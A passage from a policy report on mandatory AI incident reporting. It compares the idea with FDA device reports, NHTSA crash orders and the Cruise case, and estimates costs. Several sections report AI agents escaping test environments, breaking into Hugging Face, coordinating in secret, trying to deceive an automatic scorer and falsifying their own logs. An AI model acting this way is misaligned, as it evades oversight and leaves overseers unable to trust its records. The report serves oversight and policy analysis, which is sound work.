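According to Mills, the total covers any step by a frontier model that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, in internal tests or in the real world, so an incident is not necessarily a break-in. Some incidents arose while companies were deliberately trying to make their models misbehave, and some were failed attempts to get around a safeguard. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, if not more. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any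 other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents. The total therefore reflects the volume of testing more than the danger to the public, although a few of the incidents may be very serious.

Automated monitors add to the volume of reports. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review, and that the monitor can flag legitimate activity or miss real problems. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to companies' security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% of these alerts were genuine risks.

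An agency would probably receive a higher share of genuine reports than that, since companies would screen out some of the noise first. But suppose it received 20,000 reports, of which 5.8%, or 1,160, were genuine. An automatic filter that was right 90% of the time would pass on 1,044 genuine reports and 1,884 false alarms. Staff would have 2,928 reports to read instead of 20,000, and about two-thirds would still be noise. The filter would also discard 116 genuine reports. Staff could check for these by reading a random sample of the discarded reports. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find three or four genuine ones, enough to show that the filter was missing some.

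Severity is harder to judge from a short report, especially when the harm was small. METR (2026) graded agents' misbehavior in a progress report by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to hide its actions. These criteria are useful for triage because they don't depend on the damage done. When OpenAI's agents read public data on a Securities and Exchange Commission website, the company found no use of credentials and no changes to the agency's systems. That incident would rank low on both criteria, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face and tampered with their own records would rank high. Agencies should also be careful about what they count as a report. OpenAI told Huamani and Burke that its notices to organizations about its agents' behavior do not mean that a security incident took place.

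Triage can't help with an event that nobody has noticed. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it rated "critical". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. In other cases, nobody acts on the available evidence. For example, OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

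### The ignition switch that regulators overlooked

American road safety regulators had this second problem with General Motors. In the 2000s the company sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When it slipped, the engine cut out and the airbags failed to inflate in a crash. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

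The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had received relevant reports years earlier. In 2007 one of its officials proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in these cars, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. An agency panel rejected the proposal because it saw no clear trend when it compared the cars with similar models. The agency held a report from a Wisconsin state trooper that connected the failed airbags in one crash with the ignition switch.

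*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that NHTSA staff had overlooked the trooper's finding and did not fully understand how the airbags worked. A single employee did the first screening of about 330 consumer complaints a day. Someone who did only this for eight hours would have less than a minute and a half for each. The agency also did not follow standard statistical practice when it analyzed manufacturers' data, and did little to check that the data were complete.

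GM shares the blame, since it admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had hidden the defect from the agency. But the agency could have learned more from the information it already had. Its comparison with similar cars used much the same logic as the proportional reporting ratio, and the unremarkable result falsely reassured the agency. Stalled engines and failed airbags looked like separate problems, and only someone who knew that turning off the ignition disabled the airbags would have connected the reports.

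An AI agency could make the same mistake. It might file a report of agents leaving each other messages under "communications" and a report of missing log entries under "data quality", and see nothing unusual in either category. To connect the two reports, it would need staff who understand how agents work, and the freedom to open an investigation based on a few well-described cases.

### Finding out what happened

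The outside review of the Hugging Face breach is the most detailed investigation of AI agents made public so far. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board on which the agents had secretly coordinated.

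The breach was first reported as an attempt by the agents to steal the answers to a hacking test. After its review, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had already found other ways to produce the right answers. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on that check. A short incident report would probably have recorded only the intrusion. From METR's account, other developers can learn to check their own tests for impossible tasks and for shared software through which supposedly isolated agents can find one another.

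The review had considerable limits. It concentrated on July 7 to 13 and left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers could not question the unreleased model mainly responsible because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The data were missing a small part of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

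The reviewers could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". In one case, an AI analyst described another agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free and an agency with a small budget could not have afforded.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published review. METR says the company removed nothing else important to the review's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. It also discloses that it considered whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, and there is no sign that it suppressed any. But a reviewer that needs the company's goodwill for the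 next investigation may feel pressure to soften its criticism.

OpenAI has since made outside access more regular. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and sets out procedures for agreeing the scope, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This is better than a review arranged during a crisis, but OpenAI still chooses whom to invite.

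METR itself wants more than occasional reviews. The Decoder reports that it has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would try to establish what drove the misbehavior and how training and working conditions produced it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides causes into system causes, such as dangerous training data; contextual causes, such as hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads; and cognitive causes, such as misunderstanding a request. The Hugging Face breach arguably had all three: an unusually persistent model, impossible tasks with a shared route for communication, and a false belief about the scorer. Investigators would need access to the system, its documentation and the logs, which a company is more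 likely to provide if the law requires it.

That is the main argument for an independent board like the one Dixon and Frase propose. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes but does not regulate airlines. It can compel people to produce evidence, and it decides for itself what to examine. Since it did not write or enforce the rules, it can criticize the FAA as readily as it criticizes an airline. Federal law also keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages.

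An AI board with similar powers could have examined the weeks before July 7 and judged OpenAI's repairs. It could also have compared the breach with the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which no reviewer inside a single company can do. The difficulties are mostly practical. The board would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well, protect trade secrets and dangerous information, and buy enough computing to analyze thousands of long transcripts. It would also need AI tools that did not come from the company under investigation. These requirements would limit it to a handful of cases a year, so it would depend on the receiving agency to choose the right ones.

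## What reporting on medical AI and driverless cars has shown

Two American agencies receive mandatory reports about products that use AI. The FDA requires them for AI medical devices under rules it wrote for medical devices in general. NHTSA, the highway safety regulator, issued an order in 2021 specifically for cars that drive themselves or help the driver. Both agencies publish most of what they receive, so outsiders can examine the reports.

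### Medical devices and the FDA's database

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the FDA's core rules on device reports, which date from 1995. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The malfunction rule covers some events that hurt nobody, which the frontier AI laws mostly leave out. Events caused by user error can also be reportable. Manufacturers usually file within 30 days, or within five if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public.

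The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and the 943 reports linked to them from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product accounted for 63% of the reports: a system that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers (275). Babic and colleagues also write that more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, but that is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which the top four product types account for 82%.

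The two products with the most reports may not be the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device. Some of the glucose monitor's reports described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered severe harm, but someone could die if it happened again.

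The manufacturers classed 857 of the 943 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. The person who reported each death gave no indication that the device was responsible, so an analyst who only counted the categories would link two deaths to AI with no support from the reports.

Many reports also lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Investigators may need the date to work out which version of the software was running, and they need the location to see that several failures came from the same hospital. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more but failed because the user refused to help or never replied.

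More recently, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices manufacturers had published through regulators in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source about 826 of the devices (91%).

Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 826 with no report or notice. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, in about half of the recalls, the manufacturer or the FDA probably learned of the problem in some other way, such as through the company's own testing.

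The reports were still informative. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 52 devices with a report in MAUDE (27%), but only 29 of the other 851 (3%). Part of this difference may be because news of a recall can prompt people to report. The study appears to have counted reports made both before and after a recall.

Problems with how people used a device were among those most closely linked to recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices that had them. After allowing for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that these devices faced about 3.3 times the usual risk of recall, although the plausible range was from no increase to more than tenfold. Babic and colleagues give an example of how a correct algorithm can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A device might express a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, a statistical scale that few doctors know. A score of 2 on that scale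 means a probability of 88%, but a busy doctor could easily mistake it for a low number.

### Errors that look like ordinary results

Manufacturers recalled 2% of software-only AI devices, compared with 12% of those that also included hardware. Software may be safer because it has no parts to break, but its failures may also be harder to notice. People can see a blank screen or a cracked implant, but a tumor detector that misses a tumor shows the same clean result it would show for a healthy patient.

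One report in MAUDE describes a missed diagnosis that came to light because the patient became ill and a second test contradicted the first. In January 2019 a hospital patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow Analysis, a computer-assisted heart test. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors sent the patient for an urgent heart procedure. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst rather than to the software. If the patient had moved to another city before the pain began, the hospital might never have learned of the error.

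Even when someone does notice, it may be unclear whether the device malfunctioned. The FDA's test depends on whether the device performed as intended, and no diagnostic device is intended to be right every time. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That should happen to one in five such patients. But if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance are ill, the device is badly wrong. Babic and colleagues use this example to explain why some faults are visible only across many patients, while the reporting system collects cases one at a time.

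A loss of accuracy in one group of patients is even easier to miss. In an invented example, 1,000 patients with tumors have scans in a year. The detector finds 92% of tumors in both of two ethnic groups until a software update reduces its accuracy in the smaller group.

| Patients with tumors | Found | Missed | Missed tumors reported, if people report 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group: 900 | 828 (92%) | 72 | About 4 |
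| Smaller group: 100 | 72 (72%) | 28 | About 2 |
| Everyone: 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 | 6 |

The detector now misses more than a quarter of the tumors in the smaller group, but its overall accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points. At a reporting rate of 6%, the rate implied by the median for drug reactions, the FDA would receive about six reports in a year, perhaps from six hospitals, and each would describe an error that the device was always expected to make sometimes. Nobody could find the pattern from six reports. If the manufacturer matched all its results with later cancer diagnoses, it would find 28 misses in 100 patients against 72 in 900, a difference far too large to be chance.

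Accuracy can also fall without an update. A hospital may start using a device on patients who differ from those whose data trained it, or the link between symptoms and disease may change over time. Doctors who no longer find a tool helpful may just stop looking at it. They have no particular reason to report this, and the manufacturer has no obvious event to pass on to regulators.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on a device's performance in different groups of patients and on important changes in its training data or in where hospitals use it. These reports would address the example in the table much better than a longer incident form would. They would also require hospitals to send manufacturers the patients' eventual diagnoses, which raises questions of privacy and cost. The FDA's new public dashboard makes existing reports easier to find but doesn't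 collect any new information.

They also propose independently investigating serious injuries and deaths before a report is filed, so that the database contains fewer events the device did not cause. This would delay the most important reports. A quick first notice that marks the cause as unconfirmed would bring much of the same benefit.

### The order on automated cars

Before 2021, NHTSA had little systematic information on crashes involving automation. Its early warning reports arrived quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had automated systems. Manufacturers did not have to include a death unless someone had claimed or alleged a defect (NHTSA, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*). In June 2021 the agency used its existing power to demand reports and issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to 108 companies (Inside Global Tech, 2021).

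The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully attentive. NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. The table compares the deadlines in the last two versions.

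| What happened in the crash | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| An air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle had to be towed away | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no longer enough by itself for driver assistance |
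| Any other crash with automated driving | The following month | The following month, except for minor damage when another vehicle hit the automated one |

A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of the listed results. It does not have to decide whether the automation caused the crash. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, even if the notice is unverified and comes from a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. A company can therefore apply most of the test quickly, unlike the deception test in California's SB 53.

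NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days, while companies had to keep people available on weekends and holidays to file reports. Companies also argued that reports written so quickly were more likely to contain mistakes. In NHTSA's experience, most companies contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. An AI regulator should likewise require reports within 24 hours only if it has staff ready to act on them that quickly.

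The order also makes far more information public than the state AI laws do. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The agency publishes nearly everything else monthly, apart from personal details.

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, welcomed NHTSA's 2025 decision to keep the program but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did not do enough about companies that underreport. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged while it plans a regulation to make it permanent, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It rejected requests to add near misses, mileage and independent verification. It argued that verification would delay reports, which are most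 useful while the evidence is fresh. Staff instead compare the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints.

### What the crash figures can support

NHTSA expects 106 to 110 companies to send it about 9,574 reports a year. It estimates that 5,425 will be first reports of crashes with automated driving, 3,704 will be first reports of crashes with driver assistance, and the rest will be updates. The agency finds the estimate for driver assistance consistent with what it has received so far. The expected annual total is about ten times the number of reports that Babic and colleagues found for AI medical devices over 14 years.

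The order doesn't require companies to report mileage or the size of their fleets, so nobody can use the public data to rank them. A robotaxi company with 60 crashes in 30 million miles would look worse than one with 12 crashes in 3 million, although it crashed half as often per mile. Even mileage would not be enough for a fair comparison if one company drove mostly on quiet suburban roads and the other in a crowded city center.

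NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, warns that some cars with driver assistance send detailed crash records to their manufacturer almost immediately, while others send little or nothing. Most of these cars are privately owned, and if the owner never contacts the manufacturer, or doesn't mention that the system was on, the crash may not appear in the data. A carmaker with better crash detection can therefore look more dangerous than one that rarely hears about crashes.

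NHTSA defends the lack of mileage data on the grounds that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparison. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for an agency that wants to find crashes worth investigating, but less satisfactory for a city deciding whether to welcome a robotaxi company or for anyone checking a company's claims about its own safety.

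Avride, which develops automated driving systems, made such a claim in 2026. NHTSA began investigating the company on May 6 after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, all with a human safety monitor in the driver's seat. Its cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the road. Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, which no one can check using the order's public data. But the agency could see without a crash rate that the cars kept making the same mistakes. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could change lanes or merge without yielding, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* recounts.

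The Avride case is a good example of how useful individual reports can be when they describe events clearly. NHTSA also says the order has informed many investigations of driver assistance systems. But its investigators also learn of problems from complaints and news stories, and the agency has not shown how many of those investigations would have started without the order.

Driverless cars can behave dangerously without crashing. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation told developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire trucks and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). A robotaxi that blocks a fire truck for five minutes may lead to someone's death, but if it touches nothing, the crash-reporting order doesn't require a report. The government was also developing rules on how automated vehicles must behave on the road (Claims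 Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Officials writing these rules will need information about behavior that the crash-reporting order was not designed to collect.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then tried to pull over, a maneuver intended to make the road safer, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour (Fortune, 2023).

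Cruise filed the required one-day report with NHTSA on October 3. NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form, but Cruise's account ended with the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of the ten-day report on October 11. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its later settlement with Cruise, the company had given the agency a video of the whole event before filing the first report. NHTSA therefore had evidence of the dragging from the first day, but anyone relying on the written reports would have thought that the car hit the woman and stopped.

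California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the cars, received a different version. Its suspension order, reproduced in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), describes a meeting at which Cruise showed officials a video that ended with the first stop. Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Within days, Cruise took its entire driverless fleet off the road.

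On November 3, a month after its first report, Cruise sent NHTSA an updated one that described the dragging. It also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024).

The financial penalties came later and totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of this kind. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November it admitted to providing a false record with the intent to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, under an agreement that runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). The state utilities commission had already fined the company $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million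 for Crash Reporting Violations*. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in California.

The case depended on two features of the reporting system that designers of AI reporting could copy. First, NHTSA's form had an explicit question about what happened after the crash, so it was easy to show that Cruise had left something out. California's AI law requires only a "short and plain statement" of the incident, so a developer that described an AI agent's break-in but not what the agent did next could argue that it had complied. Second, more than one agency had information about the crash. The DMV discovered the omission by talking to another agency, which would have been less likely if Cruise had dealt with a single regulator under strict secrecy.

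The settlement covered more than the one crash. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It also had to report its mileage in each zip code every 90 days, along with software updates and traffic violations. After the scandal, NHTSA thus had the mileage needed to calculate Cruise's crash rate, but it does not ask other companies to report their mileage.

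Reports can also be truthful but late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports described crashes from several months earlier. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The 2025 order preserves the agency's right to penalize late or untruthful reports filed under earlier versions of the order. Outsiders can detect a delay of several months from the public data, but they can't check whether companies met the five-day deadline, because NHTSA publishes the month of each crash but not the day.

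### Why a crash is easier to report than a misdiagnosis

A crash happens at a particular time and place and usually leaves visible damage. The car has a license plate and a known manufacturer, and a robotaxi's cameras record what happened. A misdiagnosis may look like any other diagnosis until the patient gets worse, and by then a doctor's judgment and the disease have also affected the outcome. Misdiagnoses are therefore harder to detect and to trace to a device, which probably explains part of the difference in the number of reports. But there are also far more cars than AI medical devices, and NHTSA's order covers minor damage that has no equivalent in the FDA's rules.

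What a company can report also depends on the information it has. A robotaxi operator has the driving record and the damaged car, while the manufacturer of a privately owned car may have neither until the owner calls. The maker of a diagnostic device may have the device's result but not the patient's later history, so it can't tell whether the result was correct.

The missed tumor resembles the HeartFlow case, except that years may pass before anyone discovers the error. An agency will learn of some of these events if individual cases must be reported, but it would learn more from regular comparisons of the device's results with patients' later diagnoses. The chatbot's wrong diagnosis is even harder to detect, because there may be no hospital with a duty to connect the conversation with its outcome. NHTSA's broad definition of notice would help here, because the reporting deadline would start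 to run when the developer received a credible complaint from a relative, even if it had not yet confirmed the injury.

An agent's intrusion into another company's systems is more like a car crash, because it leaves traces. A law could follow NHTSA's example and start the reporting deadline when a developer receives notice of an intrusion, before anyone has judged its cause. The comparison is imperfect because an agent has no license plate to identify it and can falsify its logs, as OpenAI's agents did.

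NHTSA's order would not cover an event like the pathogen conversation, because it requires a physical impact. The conversation is more like the failed emergency alerts in MAUDE, where nobody suffered severe harm but a second failure could have been fatal. The FDA's malfunction rule covers such events because it is based on what would be likely to happen if the failure occurred again. If an AI law used the same test, a developer that found the conversation in its logs would have a strong reason to report it. The developer would still have to judge how likely serious harm was, which is harder for a conversation about a pathogen than for a monitor that fails to call a nurse.

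## Whether reporting reduces harm, and what it costs

NHTSA's investigation of Avride led to a recall, which is the kind of outcome supporters of reporting hope for. But nobody has yet shown that fewer people were hurt as a result.

The case for reporting is that reports inform regulators, informed regulators act, and their action reduces harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. To test whether reports inform an agency, a researcher would compare what it learned from them with what it already knew from news stories and lawsuits. To test whether the agency acts on them, the researcher would trace reports to a warning, a recall or a rule, and ask whether the agency would have issued it anyway. The claim about harm is the hardest to test because it needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from the reports, and a comparison with a place or period that had no reporting.

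More reporting may not reduce harm further if the agency can't act on the extra reports. Suppose an industry has many hazards that each cause the same amount of harm. Companies report 40% of them, the agency acts on a quarter of those, and each action halves the harm from that hazard. Total harm falls by 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. If a new law doubles the share of hazards that companies report, but the agency only has enough staff to handle the same number of cases, total harm still falls by 5%.

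### Data breaches, hospitals and airlines

The best evidence on whether reporting reduces harm comes from data breach laws. Starting with California in 2003, American states required companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data. States adopted these laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer reports of identity theft to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes between states with a law and states that did not yet have one. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

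This effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study, which had fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The true effect could be larger than 6.1%, because people who have received a breach notice may be more likely to complain to the FTC when a thief uses their data.

The result applies only partly to AI. A breach notice lets the people at risk cancel a card or freeze their credit, and it embarrasses the company in front of its customers. A confidential report to a state emergency office does neither. The finding therefore supports alerting victims and publishing reports more than reporting to a regulator. Researchers also couldn't easily repeat the study with the state AI laws, because the same few developers serve every state, and a model made safer by California's law would be safer in Texas too.

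Hospitals have a reporting system closer to the one proposed for AI, and the evidence there is weaker. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*, reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at its effects. The review found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after reading reports, but little evidence that patients did better or that managers dealt with the underlying causes of error. This doesn't prove that reporting fails. A hospital that encourages its staff to report will record more harm even if its patients are safer, so its own reports can't show whether harm has fallen. But hospitals have collected reports for decades and ought to have better evidence by now on whether reporting makes patients safer.

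Supporters of reporting often cite aviation as a success. NASA's thousands of safety alerts are good evidence that reports inform the authorities and that somebody passes the information on. The effect on crashes is much harder to isolate. After TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns the crew when the ground is too close, and that equipment probably prevented more crashes of this kind than the reports did. Engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programs for different groups of aviation workers, so even a sound estimate of the value of reporting would not show how much NASA's system contributed. It would be fairer to judge that system by following individual alerts. If pilots reported a confusing runway sign, the airport replaced it, and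 reports of that confusion stopped while other reports continued, the system deserves credit for the fix.

### What the government expects CIRCIA to cost

CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, gives an idea of what a broad reporting duty costs. When CISA published its draft rule in 2024, it estimated that 316,244 organizations would have to comply and that they would file 210,525 reports over the 11 years ending in 2033. The cost over that period would be $2.6 billion, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*.

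Those figures imply about $12,300 per report, but only part of that is for filling in the form. Every covered organization also has to preserve records and find out what the rule requires, which the draft in the Federal Register (2024) lists as a separate cost. Most would pay these costs without suffering a reportable incident, since the average organization would file about one report every 16 or 17 years. Industry's share is roughly $4,400 per organization over the whole period, or $400 a year. A company dealing with a serious break-in would pay far more than the average.

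The government would pay nearly half of the cost, mostly to receive and use the reports. CISA expected about 25,000 reports a year and asked for $116 million for the program in fiscal year 2025, SecurityWeek reported. That is about $4,600 for each report expected in a normal year, though part of the money was for building the system. The funding also has to be reliable. CISA postponed its March 2026 public meetings on the rule because the Department of Homeland Security had partly shut down, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

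Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the rule's estimated cost of $2.6 billion with an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024 alone. CISA's cost estimate works out at $244.6 million a year, so the rule would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 0.05%. If only a tenth of the losses fell on organizations that the rule could help, it would have to reduce their losses by about 0.5%. Both reductions look achievable compared with the 6.1% for breach notices, but nobody has tested CIRCIA's effect, and the same document raises the question of whether CISA can turn the reports into useful intelligence.

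### A duty on a few developers

A duty limited to frontier developers would cover perhaps 20 companies instead of 316,244. Nobody has published a full estimate for one, so the figures below are invented and deliberately generous.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Legal advice, training and record-keeping for 20 developers, at $500,000 each | $10 million |
| Writing and checking 200 reports, at 100 hours each and $300 an hour | $6 million |
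| Ten agency staff, at $250,000 each | $2.5 million |
| Five detailed investigations, at $1 million each | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$23.5 million** |

The total is about a tenth of CIRCIA's yearly cost, but each report costs nearly ten times as much. A typical cyber incident involves methods CISA's staff have seen before, while an agent's escape from a test may take weeks to explain. The $1 million for an investigation is reasonable, given that METR's review of one week at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing. A system that cost $23.5 million a year would be worth having if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 2.4 percentage points.

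The 2023 Stanford proposal claims that reporting would need relatively few technical and institutional resources. This is true of receiving reports under a narrow duty, since one employee could read all 200 in a few weeks. But finding out what happened takes two-thirds of the agency's budget in the example, and CIRCIA's estimate shows that a duty on hundreds of thousands of organizations also needs substantial resources. A government that wanted deep expertise of its own would pay much more. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, although that center would do far more than read incident reports.

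Reporting also takes attention from other work, a burden that doesn't appear in a budget. If companies can send a short notice first and explain later, their engineers can focus on containing the event. Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reports on models in internal use, partly because companies would then have less reason to rush an assessment before a release. Both ideas reduce the burden when staff are busiest without reducing what the government eventually learns.

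### What opponents say

Critics of CIRCIA object most to duplicate reporting. In *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block complains that the draft greatly expands reporting without harmonizing it with existing federal duties. CISA plans to address this through agreements to share reports with other regulators, but no company will benefit until those agreements exist. Duplication is easier to avoid for AI developers because California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. One report could serve all three states if they agreed to accept it.

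The burden on small firms is a larger concern. Of the organizations CIRCIA would cover, 310,855, or 98%, are small, according to CRN's *CISA*. An average of $400 a year won't ruin many of them, but a small water company without a lawyer may find the rule much harder to follow than a bank would. This is a weak objection to a duty on frontier developers, since a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can afford to write a report. It is a much stronger objection to proposals to cover every organization that uses an AI agent. Nobody has estimated the cost of those proposals, and their supporters should do so before asking a legislature to adopt them.

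Opponents also predict that companies will report defensively, sending everything to avoid being accused of hiding something. American banks do this. They face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions but little risk for reporting innocent ones, and they file millions of reports a year. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that governments may build systems "too broad to be actionable" if they confuse incident reporting with information sharing and incident response. So far, though, the public record of AI reporting contains more disputes about missing reports than complaints about unnecessary ones, and doctors and hospitals leave most harm unreported. Defensive reporting becomes more likely if penalties rise while the definition of an incident stays vague. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after CIRCIA passed, the government still had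 no settled definition of a reportable incident, and sees the same danger in the phrase "critical safety incident."

The last objection is that alarming stories lead to bad rules. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047 because they considered the risks behind it hypothetical, according to Mission Local. Someone who still holds that view could say that lawmakers now overreact, and will write rules for the most frightening incident of the summer instead of the most common or most preventable one. The Hugging Face breach gives this argument some support. The first accounts were wrong about the agents' motive and METR corrected them only weeks later, so a law written in July might have addressed the wrong cause.

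But lawmakers hear the stories whether or not a reporting system exists. Without one, they hear only about events that a company chose to disclose or a journalist found. Good reports would add the unremarkable cases, the causes and some idea of how often each kind of event occurs. The objection is therefore a better reason to investigate reports properly than to do without them. AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, accepts mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

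### California's first year

California has required incident reporting since January 2026, so it is the obvious place to look for American results. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of the bill that incident reporting is meant to ensure that the state tracks severe events and addresses them promptly.

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports through its portal, along with large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, these developers must send the summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are due even when no incident has occurred, so the office may have learned more from them than from incident reports.

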